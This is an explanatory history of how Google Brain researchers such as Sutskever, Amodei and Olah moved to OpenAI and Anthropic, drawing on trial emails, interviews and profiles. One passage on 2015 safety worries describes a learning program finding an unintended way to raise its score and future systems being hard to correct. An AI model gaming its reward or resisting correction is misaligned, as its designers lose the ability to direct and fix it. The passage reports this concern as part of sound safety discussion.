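# Google Brain researchers in the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic

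## Google Brain, OpenAI and Anthropic: who moved and when

From 2011 to 2023, Google Brain was Google's research group for deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that trains large neural networks on data. Some of its researchers went on to found or shape OpenAI and Anthropic, which now compete with Google. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opened in December 2015 with the Brain researcher Ilya Sutskever as research director. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two more of its founders, Chris Olah and Tom Brown, had previously worked at Google Brain.

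### Google Brain and DeepMind

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, connected by numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, example after example, until the network's outputs are close to what its designers want. The method is decades old, but it began to outperform other methods only around 2012, when researchers had enough data and computing power to train big networks.

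Google Brain started in 2011 inside Google X, the company's laboratory for long-range projects. Its founders were Greg Corrado and Jeff Dean of Google and Andrew Ng, a professor at Stanford. In 2012 the team trained a network on 10 million unlabelled images from YouTube videos, and it learned to recognize cats. Google used the team's later work in its products, including speech recognition on Android phones and photo search. In 2015 Google released TensorFlow, the group's software for building neural networks, for anyone to use. In 2017 Brain researchers introduced the transformer, the network design that today's large language models are based on.

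DeepMind had a separate history. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported $400 to $500 million (Fortune, *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race*, 2014). It specialised in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a score. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the University of Montreal, compared this to a student who hears the grade on a test but never the right answers. A month before the sale, DeepMind published a program that learned seven Atari video games using only what appeared on the screen, and played three of them better than an expert human.

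Google owned two deep learning laboratories, Brain and DeepMind. Brain had developed inside the company in California, close to its engineers and products. DeepMind was already an established organisation when it joined Google, with its own founders and research focus. Their work overlapped, since Brain also worked on robots that learn by trial, but the laboratories stayed separate until Google merged them into Google DeepMind in April 2023. Profiles that use the merged name for someone's work in 2015 or 2016 therefore leave it unclear which laboratory the person worked in.

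The Brain founders have since left Google too. Ng had moved to the Chinese company Baidu by the time OpenAI opened. Dean joined Google in mid-1999, according to Dean's own page, *Jeffrey Dean*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind shakeup* that Dean left in August 2026 to found a startup, Discovery Loop, with three colleagues. One of them was Quoc Le, who had been on the Brain team with Sutskever in 2014.

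### Why the experts were at Google

Sutskever came to Google through its purchase of DNNresearch in March 2013, for an undisclosed sum. He had incorporated the company in 2012 with Geoffrey Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky, a fellow student at the University of Toronto. The three had worked there on a network, trained on about a million images, that recognised objects in photographs far better than any earlier program. The university's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* announced that both students would move to Google and that Hinton would divide the year between Google and the university. DNNresearch was only months old, and Google was in effect hiring three people and their method.

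Google bought DeepMind for the same reason, at a much higher price. *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (MIT Technology Review, 2014) included an estimate by Bengio that the world had only about 50 experts in deep learning, many of them still graduate students, and that about a dozen worked at DeepMind. If Bengio was right, Google acquired roughly a quarter of the field in one week and paid over $30 million per expert, assuming the company's other assets were worth nothing. His estimate was a guess, and the field had no agreed boundary. Before the deal, Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, put the company's share of the leading experts in machine learning, the wider discipline, at "less than 50 percent but certainly more than 5 percent".

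Money was part of the attraction. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, compared the salaries of deep learning experts to those of first-year NFL quarterbacks. But Norvig stressed Google's computers and data, which a university could not match at any salary. Google had offered Hinton the chance to run models a hundred times bigger than anyone else's, and it kept a copy of the web for anyone who needed it. Not everybody accepted. Bengio stayed in Montreal, and Yann LeCun, the third of the field's senior figures, went to Facebook. In 2015 Google had a strong position but not a monopoly, and anyone starting a rival laboratory had good reason to look for recruits there.

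### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, without needing to make money for shareholders (OpenAI, 2015). Its co-chairs were Elon Musk and Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator. Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. Donors had committed $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the first few years. According to *Who is Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023), Musk meant OpenAI to be a counterweight to Google. OpenAI later took billions of dollars from Microsoft and gave up its purely non-profit form. It released ChatGPT in late 2022.

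According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Who is Chris Olah?*, seven people, including Amodei and Olah, left OpenAI over concerns about AI safety and then founded Anthropic. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Investors valued it at $965 billion in the first half of 2026.

### People and dates

The table lists the former Google researchers whose part in this history is confirmed. "Staff" means an ordinary research or engineering post. None of the six is confirmed to have been a resident (a member of the Google Brain Residency, the group's paid training programme of about a year).

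| Person | At Google Brain | Status there | At OpenAI | At Anthropic | Latest confirmed post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | 2013–2015 | Staff | 2015–2024, co-founder | – | Chief executive of Safe Superintelligence (July 2026) |
| Ian Goodfellow | To March 2016; March 2017–2019 | Staff | March 2016–March 2017 | – | Left Google DeepMind in 2025 |
| Dario Amodei | To mid-2016 | Staff | 2016–2020 | 2021 on, co-founder | Chief executive of Anthropic |
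| Chris Olah | 2015–2018 | Intern, then staff | 2018–2020 | 2021 on, co-founder | Interpretability research lead at Anthropic |
| Tom Brown | Dates unconfirmed | Staff | To the winter of 2020–21 | 2021 on, co-founder | Head of Anthropic's computing infrastructure team |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Before 2015, at Google; team unconfirmed | Intern | 2015 on, co-founder | – | At OpenAI (July 2024) |

Secondary profiles disagree on several of these dates. One dates Sutskever's recruitment to 2014, which is very unlikely given reports from the day OpenAI opened. Popular Science's *New ‘OpenAI’ Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel* described him as still a research scientist at Google, while Fortune (2015) called him a former one. The two reports contradict each other, but only by days or weeks, and both fit a move at the end of 2015. Mollman also gives 2015, but the same article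 dates the Toronto image network to 2021, nine years late, so it would be weak evidence on its own.

*Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, states that Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with two partners in June 2024 and became chief executive after one of them left in 2025. The company has no product. In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia took a substantial stake in it. The investment should let the company increase its computing power tenfold within a year, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026).

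Olah led interpretability research at OpenAI after working at Google Brain, according to Olah's own page, *Christopher Olah*. (Interpretability is research into what a neural network has learned and how it computes its outputs.) Some profiles wrongly have Olah at Google until 2021, which leaves no time at OpenAI. Olah's page gives no years, so the years in the table come from Quiroz-Gutierrez, who writes that Olah started at Google Brain as an intern in 2015, became a research scientist, and moved to OpenAI in 2018.

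Amodei's page, *Dario Amodei*, lists the positions of senior research scientist at Google Brain and then vice president of research at OpenAI, without dates. In an August 2016 staff announcement, OpenAI introduced Amodei as a new arrival from Google Brain who had earlier been a lead author of Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system. Amodei's start date at Google is less certain.

Brown's dates are the least well supported in the table. The Org's *Tom Brown*, a profile on a site that collects company organisation charts, lists Brown as a member of Google Brain's technical staff who worked with Goodfellow's group on adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs designed to fool a network and defences against them. Goodfellow was at Google until March 2016 and again from March 2017 to 2019, according to the encyclopedia entry *Ian Goodfellow*, so the two probably overlapped in one of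 those periods. Brown then led the engineering of GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI published in 2020. NeuronFeed's *Tom Brown* dates Brown's departure from OpenAI to 2021, while Quiroz-Gutierrez dates the departure of Anthropic's founding group to 2020. Colleagues left at different points over the winter of 2020–21, which may fully explain the discrepancy.

Zaremba is a marginal case. *Only 4 of OpenAI's 11 Founders Are Still With the Company* (2024) mentions that he interned at Google, Nvidia and Meta during his doctorate, but does not specify Google Brain. An internship is also much weaker evidence of Google's influence than years on the staff.

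Of the eleven people whom OpenAI named as co-chairs, officers or founding members in December 2015, Sutskever is the only one known to have come straight from the Google Brain staff. Goodfellow and Amodei followed within nine months, and Olah after more than two years. Goodfellow went back to Google after about a year. Nobody in the table went directly from Google Brain to Anthropic. Amodei, Olah and Brown all worked at OpenAI in between, Amodei for four years, before joining Anthropic in 2021.

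Moving between OpenAI and Anthropic did not require having worked at Google Brain either. John Schulman, an OpenAI founder, wrote a paper on AI safety problems with Amodei and Olah in 2016. He later worked briefly at Anthropic before leaving for a startup run by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, according to Goldman's *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup* (2025). In May 2026, Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI founder, joined the Anthropic team that trains the base versions of Claude, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026).

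It is harder to say how much of these companies' broader leadership came from Google. In *Google Is the Training Ground for Other AI Companies*, Pasricha reviewed the work histories of the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, another language model developer, and repeatedly found Google among their former employers. But that finding covers DeepMind as well as Brain, and it describes the companies' later management rather than their founders.

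### What "AI safety research" meant in 2015

AI safety research is work on keeping AI systems from causing harm. A large part of it today is testing chatbots for dangerous answers. In 2015, chatbots of the present kind did not exist, and people used the phrase "AI safety" for largely unrelated worries.

One worry, which Musk had in mind when OpenAI opened, was who would control powerful AI and what they would do with it. In remarks reprinted in The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company*, he argued that the best protection against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group could hold an overwhelming advantage. OpenAI's promises to publish its research and share its patents fit that view.

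The other worry was that an AI system could do damage even when everyone involved meant well, because its designers have to put what they want into a form that a computer can optimise, and they may leave something out. If a program that learns from a score, as DeepMind's did with Atari games, finds an unintended way to raise the score, training will reinforce that behaviour. This is harmless in a video game but could cause an accident in a machine that controls real equipment. Some people also worried that future systems more capable than their makers might be very hard to correct. Spreading AI widely does not make a badly designed system safer, and it may make things worse.

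OpenAI's launch announcement mentioned, in half a sentence, how much human-level AI "could damage society if built or used incorrectly". It did not use the word "safety" or set out any research on the subject. Sutskever gave a similar order of priorities in a later interview with the University of Toronto (Haikara, *This U of T alum is leading AI research*). Asked about OpenAI's current research, he described robots that could clean a room and programs that could learn to use almost any software, then added safety and security as something "slightly longer-term".

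The views of Google's leaders are harder to establish. On a November 2023 podcast cited by Mollman, Musk said that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, did not care about AI safety, which had alarmed Musk years before. This is a late recollection from an interested party, since Musk by then owned a competing AI company. Google set up an AI ethics board after buying DeepMind, but both companies declined to disclose its members. Many researchers thought concern about AI safety was premature. In MIT Technology Review's 2014 article, Bengio told readers not to worry about what the first company with a true AI might do, because industry was still far from having one.

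By August 2016 the language used about AI safety had become more specific. When OpenAI introduced Amodei, it described his paper with Olah, Schulman and others as being about "accidents in machine learning systems". That wording treats safety as a matter of design faults in the kind of system that engineers at Google Brain and OpenAI were already building, and leaves aside who owns AI and how far off human-level machines are.

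## The competing accounts of what the researchers took and what Google lost

Anthropic started in 2021 with a safety agenda that included interpretability, the accident problems that Amodei, Olah and others had listed in 2016, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly. The founders also relied on scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how a model's error falls as its size, data and computing power grow.

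Accounts differ on whether this agenda came from Google Brain, OpenAI, or a circle of friends and funders who knew one another before they worked at either lab. They also differ on whether the departures depleted Google's safety research, or whether that research was based mainly at DeepMind and grew regardless. Sutskever hardly figures in either dispute, because the research in question is that of Amodei, Olah and their colleagues.

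Most of these views come from remarks in interviews and announcements, and few of the speakers were trying to settle who deserved credit. Amodei alone has said things that support all three accounts of the agenda's origin.

### Google Brain as the source

Google announced *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) in June 2016. The same day, Krakovna (2016) called it a milestone and "Google Brain's agenda" in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. There are some grounds for crediting the agenda to Google Brain. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists Google Brain as the employer of three of its six authors, including Amodei and Olah, who led the work, and thanks the Brain team for "encouraging us to publish this work".

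Interpretability is a similar case. Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Olah worked on it "first at Google, and then at OpenAI". Olah's 2017 studies of feature visualization, which generates images that strongly activate a chosen part of a network, date from his years at Google Brain. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), counts those studies among the foundations of modern mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to explain a network's internal computations.

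The strongest argument is that Google Brain supported this work when it was unfashionable. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among its founders that Anthropic published, one of them recalled that "a lot of people didn't take safety seriously" when the paper came out. Google Brain nevertheless paid Amodei and Olah, gave them colleagues to argue with and let them publish. On this view, OpenAI and Anthropic continued work that Google had started.

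Krakovna was describing one paper and Amodei one field, so the claim that Google Brain was the source of the whole agenda is a reconstruction. The claim is difficult to support even for the paper. Although Google had good reason to claim the paper as its own, Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* on Google's research blog, presented it as a collaboration among scientists at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

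### OpenAI as the source

Anthropic's business is training large language models, and much of its safety research studies them. Amodei left Google Brain before anyone could do such research on a model like GPT-3. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he dated the discovery of scaling to 2019 and 2020 and credited "a group within OpenAI, which eventually became my cofounders at Anthropic". The group measured how models improved when training one still cost $1,000 or $10,000, and forecast that the trend would continue at many thousands of times that cost. If it did, the models would have large consequences for the economy and national security, and the group concluded that somebody had to build them with great care.

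The founders describe scaling and safety as one project from the start. In the conversation Anthropic published, one speaker said that RLHF on top of language models was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the smaller models were not clever enough for it to work. Another recalled that the scaling research belonged to the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI. The team thought good forecasts of AI progress would persuade people to take safety seriously.

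In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Dario Amodei recalled that Anthropic's future founders were already making a "focused bet" on "scaling plus safety" at OpenAI, and left because they wanted a whole organisation devoted to it. If he remembers correctly, they had the plan for Anthropic at OpenAI before they founded the company.

OpenAI also has a claim on interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report in *Mechanistic?* that Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of posts by OpenAI researchers in 2020 and 2021. (A circuit is a group of features and the weights connecting them that together carry out an identifiable computation.) One of Anthropic's founders now thinks that the 2016 paper's list was "not really the right problems". A defender of the OpenAI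 account can therefore grant that Google Brain came first but argue that little of what it contributed survived into Anthropic's programme.

The press often describes Anthropic in these terms. The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026) introduces them as "seven former OpenAI employees", which is accurate about their last employer but doesn't show where their ideas came from. Amodei's own words, which at first seem generous to OpenAI, also sound more like praise for his colleagues than for the company. He credits a group within OpenAI, adds that many people there doubted the scaling hypothesis, and complains that its leaders did not take the consequences seriously enough.

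The language models themselves also depended on Google Brain's transformer, but OpenAI could use that design without inheriting any view about safety.

### Friends and funders as the source

Olah said in the founders' conversation that he had not met the others through Google. He had met several of them at 19, before he worked there, on his first visit to the San Francisco Bay Area. Amodei and Jared Kaplan, a physicist who later co-founded Anthropic, were both there. Amodei similarly said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that the founders had "known each other for a long time", many of them through physics, and had long been familiar with the arguments about AI safety.

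Brown tells a similar story about his own start. In IANS's *Friends' AI warning changed Anthropic CEO's career* (2026), he recalls that friends told him in 2014 that AI might reach human-level intelligence within their lifetimes. He began teaching himself the subject about a year before OpenAI existed. The article does not name the friends, so it shows that the worry was circulating among friends but not that this particular circle passed it on.

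The circle included funders. Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015) records a conversation about AI risk between the organisation and Christiano, who later coauthored the 2016 paper. It dates from seven months before OpenAI opened. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI and disclosed its connections with the recipient. According to its *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Amodei and Christiano were both technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky, its executive director. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who later co-founded Anthropic and became its president.

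In the strongest version of this account, the labs were places where a group of like-minded people got salaries and computers. The group brought its concerns to Google Brain, then to OpenAI, and finally set up its own company. The 2016 paper fits this account fairly well, since its authors worked at four institutions and thanked Karnofsky and Kaplan for discussions. Some journalists widen the group to a whole movement. For example, the headline of *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) refers to "the safety movement that helped create it".

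The founders tell these stories to explain how they came to work together. The conclusion that neither lab was the source of their agenda is a reconstruction that goes further than the stories do. Friendship and a shared house show that people could exchange ideas, but not which ideas they exchanged. The disclosure about the house also came nine months after the 2016 paper, when Amodei had already left Google. Friendship also does not explain the scaling laws, which came out of experiments at OpenAI.

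### Did Google lose its safety research?

The claim that the departures drained Google's safety research is inferred from several facts. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who led the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, both left Google Brain. Olah then built up mechanistic interpretability at OpenAI and Anthropic, where Google could read the results but could not direct the research. When Amodei later compared the companies in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he credited Google DeepMind with "some interpretability efforts" and urged it to do more.

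Such losses are worse in a small research field. One of the founders recalled talking to 20 researchers at Google Brain to win support for publishing the 2016 paper. If safety research there depended on a few people willing to do that sort of persuading, then when two of them left, Google lost both their work and any students and colleagues they would have drawn in.

This argument calls for caution. Amodei runs a competitor of Google and was arguing for more interpretability research everywhere, so he had no reason to flatter anyone else's efforts. The research programme had also only just begun. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was mainly a list of open problems, so there was little existing work to lose, and the argument depends heavily on what Amodei and Olah would have gone on to do.

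In the rival account, Google's safety research was centred at DeepMind in London. This account is also a reconstruction, though parts of it appear in sources from the time. Krakovna pointed out in 2016 that Google Brain's paper followed "on the heels of" one by DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, about interrupting a learning system without unintended effects. DeepMind later produced its own safety agenda. AI Watch, an online index of AI safety research, lists its authors as Jan Leike, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and four others. This work did not depend on Amodei or Olah. On this view, Google Brain was a secondary site that a few people left, while Google's main safety group kept growing elsewhere in the company.

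Open Philanthropy offers some indirect support. In 2017 it named OpenAI and DeepMind, not Google Brain, as the two organisations that best met its criteria for a close partnership. But the criteria were that a lab explicitly aim at transformative AI, advance the state of the art and employ top researchers, so a lab could meet them all without doing any safety research.

Some time after Anthropic's founding, Open Philanthropy listed research groups working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend. The list included Anthropic and teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, but not Google Brain. This omission could support either account, since Google Brain may have lost its safety researchers or may never have had a team of that kind. Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that the list was incomplete.

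The two accounts of Google's loss are largely compatible, since Google Brain could have lost most of its safety research while Google as a whole did more of it each year. They conflict only over whether DeepMind's work replaced what Olah and Amodei would have done at Google Brain, or would have been done alongside it if they had stayed.

### Where the accounts disagree

The dispute is partly about what it means for an idea to originate somewhere. If the origin is where the idea was first written down, much of the agenda came from none of the three proposed sources. Barez and colleagues trace interpretability back to Hinton's work of 1986, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes the 2016 paper as a survey of 170 others. If the origin is where someone turned scattered ideas into a programme that others could join, Google Brain has a good claim to the accident problems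 and a fair one to interpretability. If it is where someone made a method work on large language models, OpenAI has the strongest claim.

Saphra and Wiegreffe credit Olah with the term "mechanistic interpretability", but they also show that language researchers had pursued similar aims for years under other names, and that the newcomers often failed to engage with that work. The origin of the term can therefore be a misleading guide to the origin of the research. The relevant evidence is the 2016 paper's references and drafting history, Olah's publications from Google Brain, OpenAI's papers on human feedback and scaling, and a tally of where each of Anthropic's first lines of research began.

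The accounts also differ on whether a research agenda belongs to a person or an institution. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Olah is "the founder of the field of mechanistic interpretability", which would mean the field moved whenever Olah did. AI Watch similarly lists interpretability under Olah's name alone, though it lists DeepMind's agenda under DeepMind. But researchers need computers, colleagues and permission to publish, and an employer can refuse any of these. Computing power may have mattered less than one would expect in the early scaling work, which by Amodei's estimate needed only the budget of an academic grant. Relevant evidence includes career records, coauthorships and the later work of people who trained at Google Brain. It would be especially useful to know whether a line of research continued at a lab after its leader left, and whether the leader's own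 work changed at the next lab.

Any claim about what Google lost depends on the hardest question, which is what would have happened had the researchers stayed. Amodei has called the years since he left OpenAI "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of running an AI company. Google's case lacks even that comparison, because there is no second Google Brain that kept Amodei and Olah. The indirect evidence includes their reasons for leaving, the terms Google was willing to offer, and its safety publications and staffing before and after each departure. The closest test case is Goodfellow, who returned to Google, but he mainly worked on adversarial machine learning, and Google might have treated Amodei's or Olah's plans quite differently.

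## How OpenAI hired Ilya Sutskever despite Google's offer

Google tried to keep Ilya Sutskever. In May 2026 he testified that the company had offered him $6 million a year when OpenAI was starting. He turned the offer down and became OpenAI's research director in December 2015.

Most of the evidence about Sutskever's move comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit Elon Musk filed in 2024. Musk accused OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of betraying the company's non-profit mission in order to enrich themselves, and a jury rejected the suit in May 2026, according to Tabios (2026) in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The case made public emails the founders exchanged in 2015. The founders didn't write them with a trial in mind, so they are the best guide to dates and to who knew what at the time.

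The founders testified more than ten years later. Musk was the plaintiff and Altman and Brockman were defendants, so all three had reasons to tell the story in their own favour. Sutskever was not a party, but he also had a lot at stake. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he valued his OpenAI shares at about $7 billion, and Musk was seeking $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and its backer Microsoft.

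### From Altman's first email to the Rosewood dinner

Altman, then at Y Combinator (YC), emailed Musk on the evening of 25 May 2015. He wrote that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked what Musk thought of a "Manhattan Project for AI" at YC. A non-profit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the people building it would get startup-like pay if it worked. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation".

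Altman thought he could recruit many of the top 50 or so people in the field. Bengio estimated that the whole field had only about that many people, and a good number of them already worked for Google, so Altman would almost certainly have to compete with Google for staff.

On 24 June Altman sent Musk a fuller proposal, which Field lists among the trial exhibits in The Verge's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. He wanted to start with seven to ten people, who would build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". He wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". He also hoped Musk would come by about once a month, or at least support the project in public, because that would help with recruiting. Musk answered "Agree on all". Neither man had yet mentioned a particular researcher.

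Brockman got involved that summer, having just left Stripe. In *My path to OpenAI*, a blog post from about a year later, he recalls that Altman was already talking about an AI lab at YC when the two first discussed Brockman's future. Brockman knew little about deep learning and asked two friends, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, for reading suggestions. In June he asked Altman what the lab was for, and Altman said it was "to build safe human-level AI".

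About a month after that call, Altman arranged a dinner in Menlo Park, south of San Francisco. Brockman's post lists the guests as himself, Sutskever, Musk, Altman, Amodei, Olah, Paul Christiano and "a few others". The timing in that post suggests July, but a later post by Brockman dates the dinner to August 2015. People often call it the Rosewood dinner, after a hotel. Brockman does not name the venue, and the business blogger Louzon names it only with the word "reportedly". The chain has a hotel in Menlo Park, so the story is plausible, but the evidence for the venue is much thinner than the evidence for the guests.

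The guests talked about how far off human-level AI was and what it would take to build it. By Brockman's account, they spent most of the conversation on what kind of organisation could make sure that AI was beneficial. They settled on a non-profit, because any other incentive would compete with the mission. It also had to do leading research, which required the best researchers. Google and Facebook had already hired many of them, but the group decided it was "not obviously impossible" to bring such people together in a new lab.

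Brockman, who had not met Sutskever before, remembers him as the clear technical expert at the table, who could explain exactly what current systems could and could not do. Altman drove Brockman back to the city afterwards, and Brockman volunteered to work on the project full time. Amodei did not join until the following summer.

The project now had a rich backer and two capable organisers, but it lacked what Brockman later called "an AI technical visionary". Sutskever fitted that description best among the dinner guests who might be persuaded to leave their jobs. He had helped build the Toronto image network and had done research at Google for more than two years.

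### Sutskever in the planning, November 2015

By November Sutskever was helping to plan a competitor to his employer. On 20 November Altman told Musk that he wanted Musk, himself and "Ilya" on the board of the new non-profit. The board would elect two outsiders, and the lab would need the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk replied that the lab should be independent of YC and that he disliked the legal structure, but he did not object to Sutskever. OpenAI (2024) published both emails in its defence during the lawsuit.

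Two days later Brockman told Musk that he, Altman and Sutskever were trying to think of a new name. Musk had already suggested "Freemind" in an email that Field dates to the same month. He meant it as the opposite of what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He had just spoken to Brockman by phone and was "super impressed with everyone so far".

Later emails show that Sutskever's colleagues did not regard his decision as settled. In the emails above, he looks like a founder who had already decided because he was willing to sit on a board and discuss names, but that was not the same as resigning from Google.

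Recruitment also shaped how the founders presented the lab. Brockman told Musk that the announcement had to appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire", and attached an offer letter with a salary of $175,000. Musk thought a $100 million budget would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, so he wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not give. On the podcast Farnam Street, Brockman described an early retreat in Napa where the group drew up a three-step technical plan that OpenAI followed for a decade.

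On 8 December, the day the founders filed OpenAI's articles of incorporation, Musk told Altman that the "whole point" of the announcement was to attract top talent. In his draft, Musk admitted that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer" and hoped that the best people in the field would care more about the goal. OpenAI left out the remark about pay in the published version and warned readers only that the work was difficult. Musk evidently expected other companies to outbid OpenAI and did not think it could win by matching their offers.

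Sutskever had a similar view of the promise of openness. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, he wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that it would make sense to become less open as the lab got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes".

### 11 December 2015

At 11:30 on the morning of the launch, Altman wrote to Musk that he had "just got word" that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI the next day, "to try to kill it". He said DeepMind's people were already "cornering" recruits at NIPS, the main annual conference on neural networks, held that week. He asked whether he could immediately raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

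Musk singled out Sutskever, asking, "Has Ilya come back with a solid yes?" He offered to phone anyone who seemed unsure and said the matter was his top priority.

At 12:15 Altman replied that Sutskever was committed and "just gave his word". Twenty minutes later he reported that everyone felt great and some were saying "bring on the deepmind offers". The news would go out at 1:30 p.m. Pacific time. If the times on Altman's emails are also Pacific, Sutskever agreed a little over an hour before OpenAI announced him as its research director.

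The exact times are somewhat uncertain. Altman's email of 20 November is stamped 10:48 in a transcription of the court documents and 11:48 in the copy OpenAI published, perhaps because the copies came from mailboxes in different time zones. An error of an hour or two on 11 December would lengthen the gap but not change the order of events. At 4:41 that afternoon Musk congratulated the new team, with Sutskever first among the recipients, and told them they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin".

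Sutskever's late decision may also explain why Popular Science still described him as a Google scientist when OpenAI opened, since he had hardly had time to resign.

### Google's offer of $6 million a year

Sutskever testified in federal court in Oakland on 11 May 2026. According to *Musk v. Altman trial week 3* (2026), the legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World's report on that day's testimony, he said that Google had offered him $6 million a year and that he turned the offer down to work with OpenAI at its inception. The blog mentions the offer in only one sentence, and Reuters left it out of its own report, so it is unclear whether the $6 million was salary or included Google stock, and on what day Google made the offer.

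The blog describes it as an offer to work for DeepMind, which would mean Google was proposing to move Sutskever from Google Brain to its London laboratory. This seems more likely to be a confusion caused by the later merged name, Google DeepMind. Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site that covered the trial, made a similar mistake when it placed Sutskever at DeepMind in 2015. Either way, the money would have come from Google.

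An email that Brockman sent to Musk on 21 February 2016, with a copy to Altman, supports Sutskever's testimony. Brockman was trying to hire Ian Goodfellow from Google Brain, and he wrote that he did not know what would happen if Google started "throwing around the numbers they threw at Ilya". He was writing ten weeks after OpenAI's launch to two people who had followed Sutskever's recruitment closely, and he had nothing to gain by inventing a bidding war. The email is good evidence that Google made a very large offer, but it gives no figure, so the amount depends on Sutskever's memory.

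Google's offer was about 34 times the $175,000 in OpenAI's standard letter. The real gap may have been smaller, because Brockman listed Sutskever among three "special cases" whose pay did not follow the usual scale. Even so, Sutskever must have had a strong reason to refuse that much money, or strong doubts about staying at Google.

Sutskever's shares in OpenAI were later worth $7 billion, more than a thousand years of pay at the rate Google offered. But nobody deciding in December 2015 could reasonably have counted on a fortune from OpenAI, which was then a non-profit with no shares to give. It did offer its first employees some stock in YC.

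At the trial Sutskever also denied ever promising Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit, and said its mission was "larger than" its structure. This is consistent with his having joined for the mission, but it is weak evidence of what he thought in 2015, because when he testified he was a major shareholder in a company that had since changed its structure.

### Did DeepMind make its counteroffers?

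Altman's warning on 11 December concerned offers he expected DeepMind to make to the whole founding team the next day, rather than Google's offer to Sutskever, who by then had already given his word. "Counteroffer" was also a loose term for most of these offers, because an employer makes a counteroffer to keep its own staff, and none of OpenAI's founding members appears to have been a DeepMind employee at the time. For people finishing a doctorate or leaving another company, DeepMind would have been a competing employer.

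Altman was passing on a rumour and did not tell Musk where he had heard it, but OpenAI acted on it. Brockman recalled in his February email that the lab raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 the day after the launch and asked each of them to personally promise to ignore all counteroffers.

The same email is the best evidence on whether the offers came. In it, Brockman listed what other companies were paying or offering to people whom OpenAI had hired or wanted. The only item about DeepMind says it had offered "John", almost certainly the OpenAI founder John Schulman, $250,000 a year in total, and that he thought he could easily negotiate this up to $300,000. Brockman gave no date, so DeepMind may have made the offer well before the launch. The offer was lower than the $275,000 salary that OpenAI's founding team was getting by February. Facebook had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba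 far more, about $1.25 million a year.

Brockman was asking Musk how much to pay, and Musk was preoccupied with DeepMind. If DeepMind had made a round of massive offers in December, Brockman would probably have mentioned them. He might not have heard about some, since people who had promised to ignore such offers had little reason to report them. Still, DeepMind probably did not carry out the plan on anything like the scale Altman feared. If it did, the plan failed, because no founding member seems to have left for DeepMind in the weeks after the launch.

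### Who persuaded Sutskever?

Musk has long taken much of the credit for recruiting Sutskever. In November 2023, soon after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Fortune (2023) reported that Musk had played a big role in persuading Sutskever to join and quoted Musk calling him the "linchpin for OpenAI being successful". In court in April 2026, Musk again claimed a central part in recruiting him.

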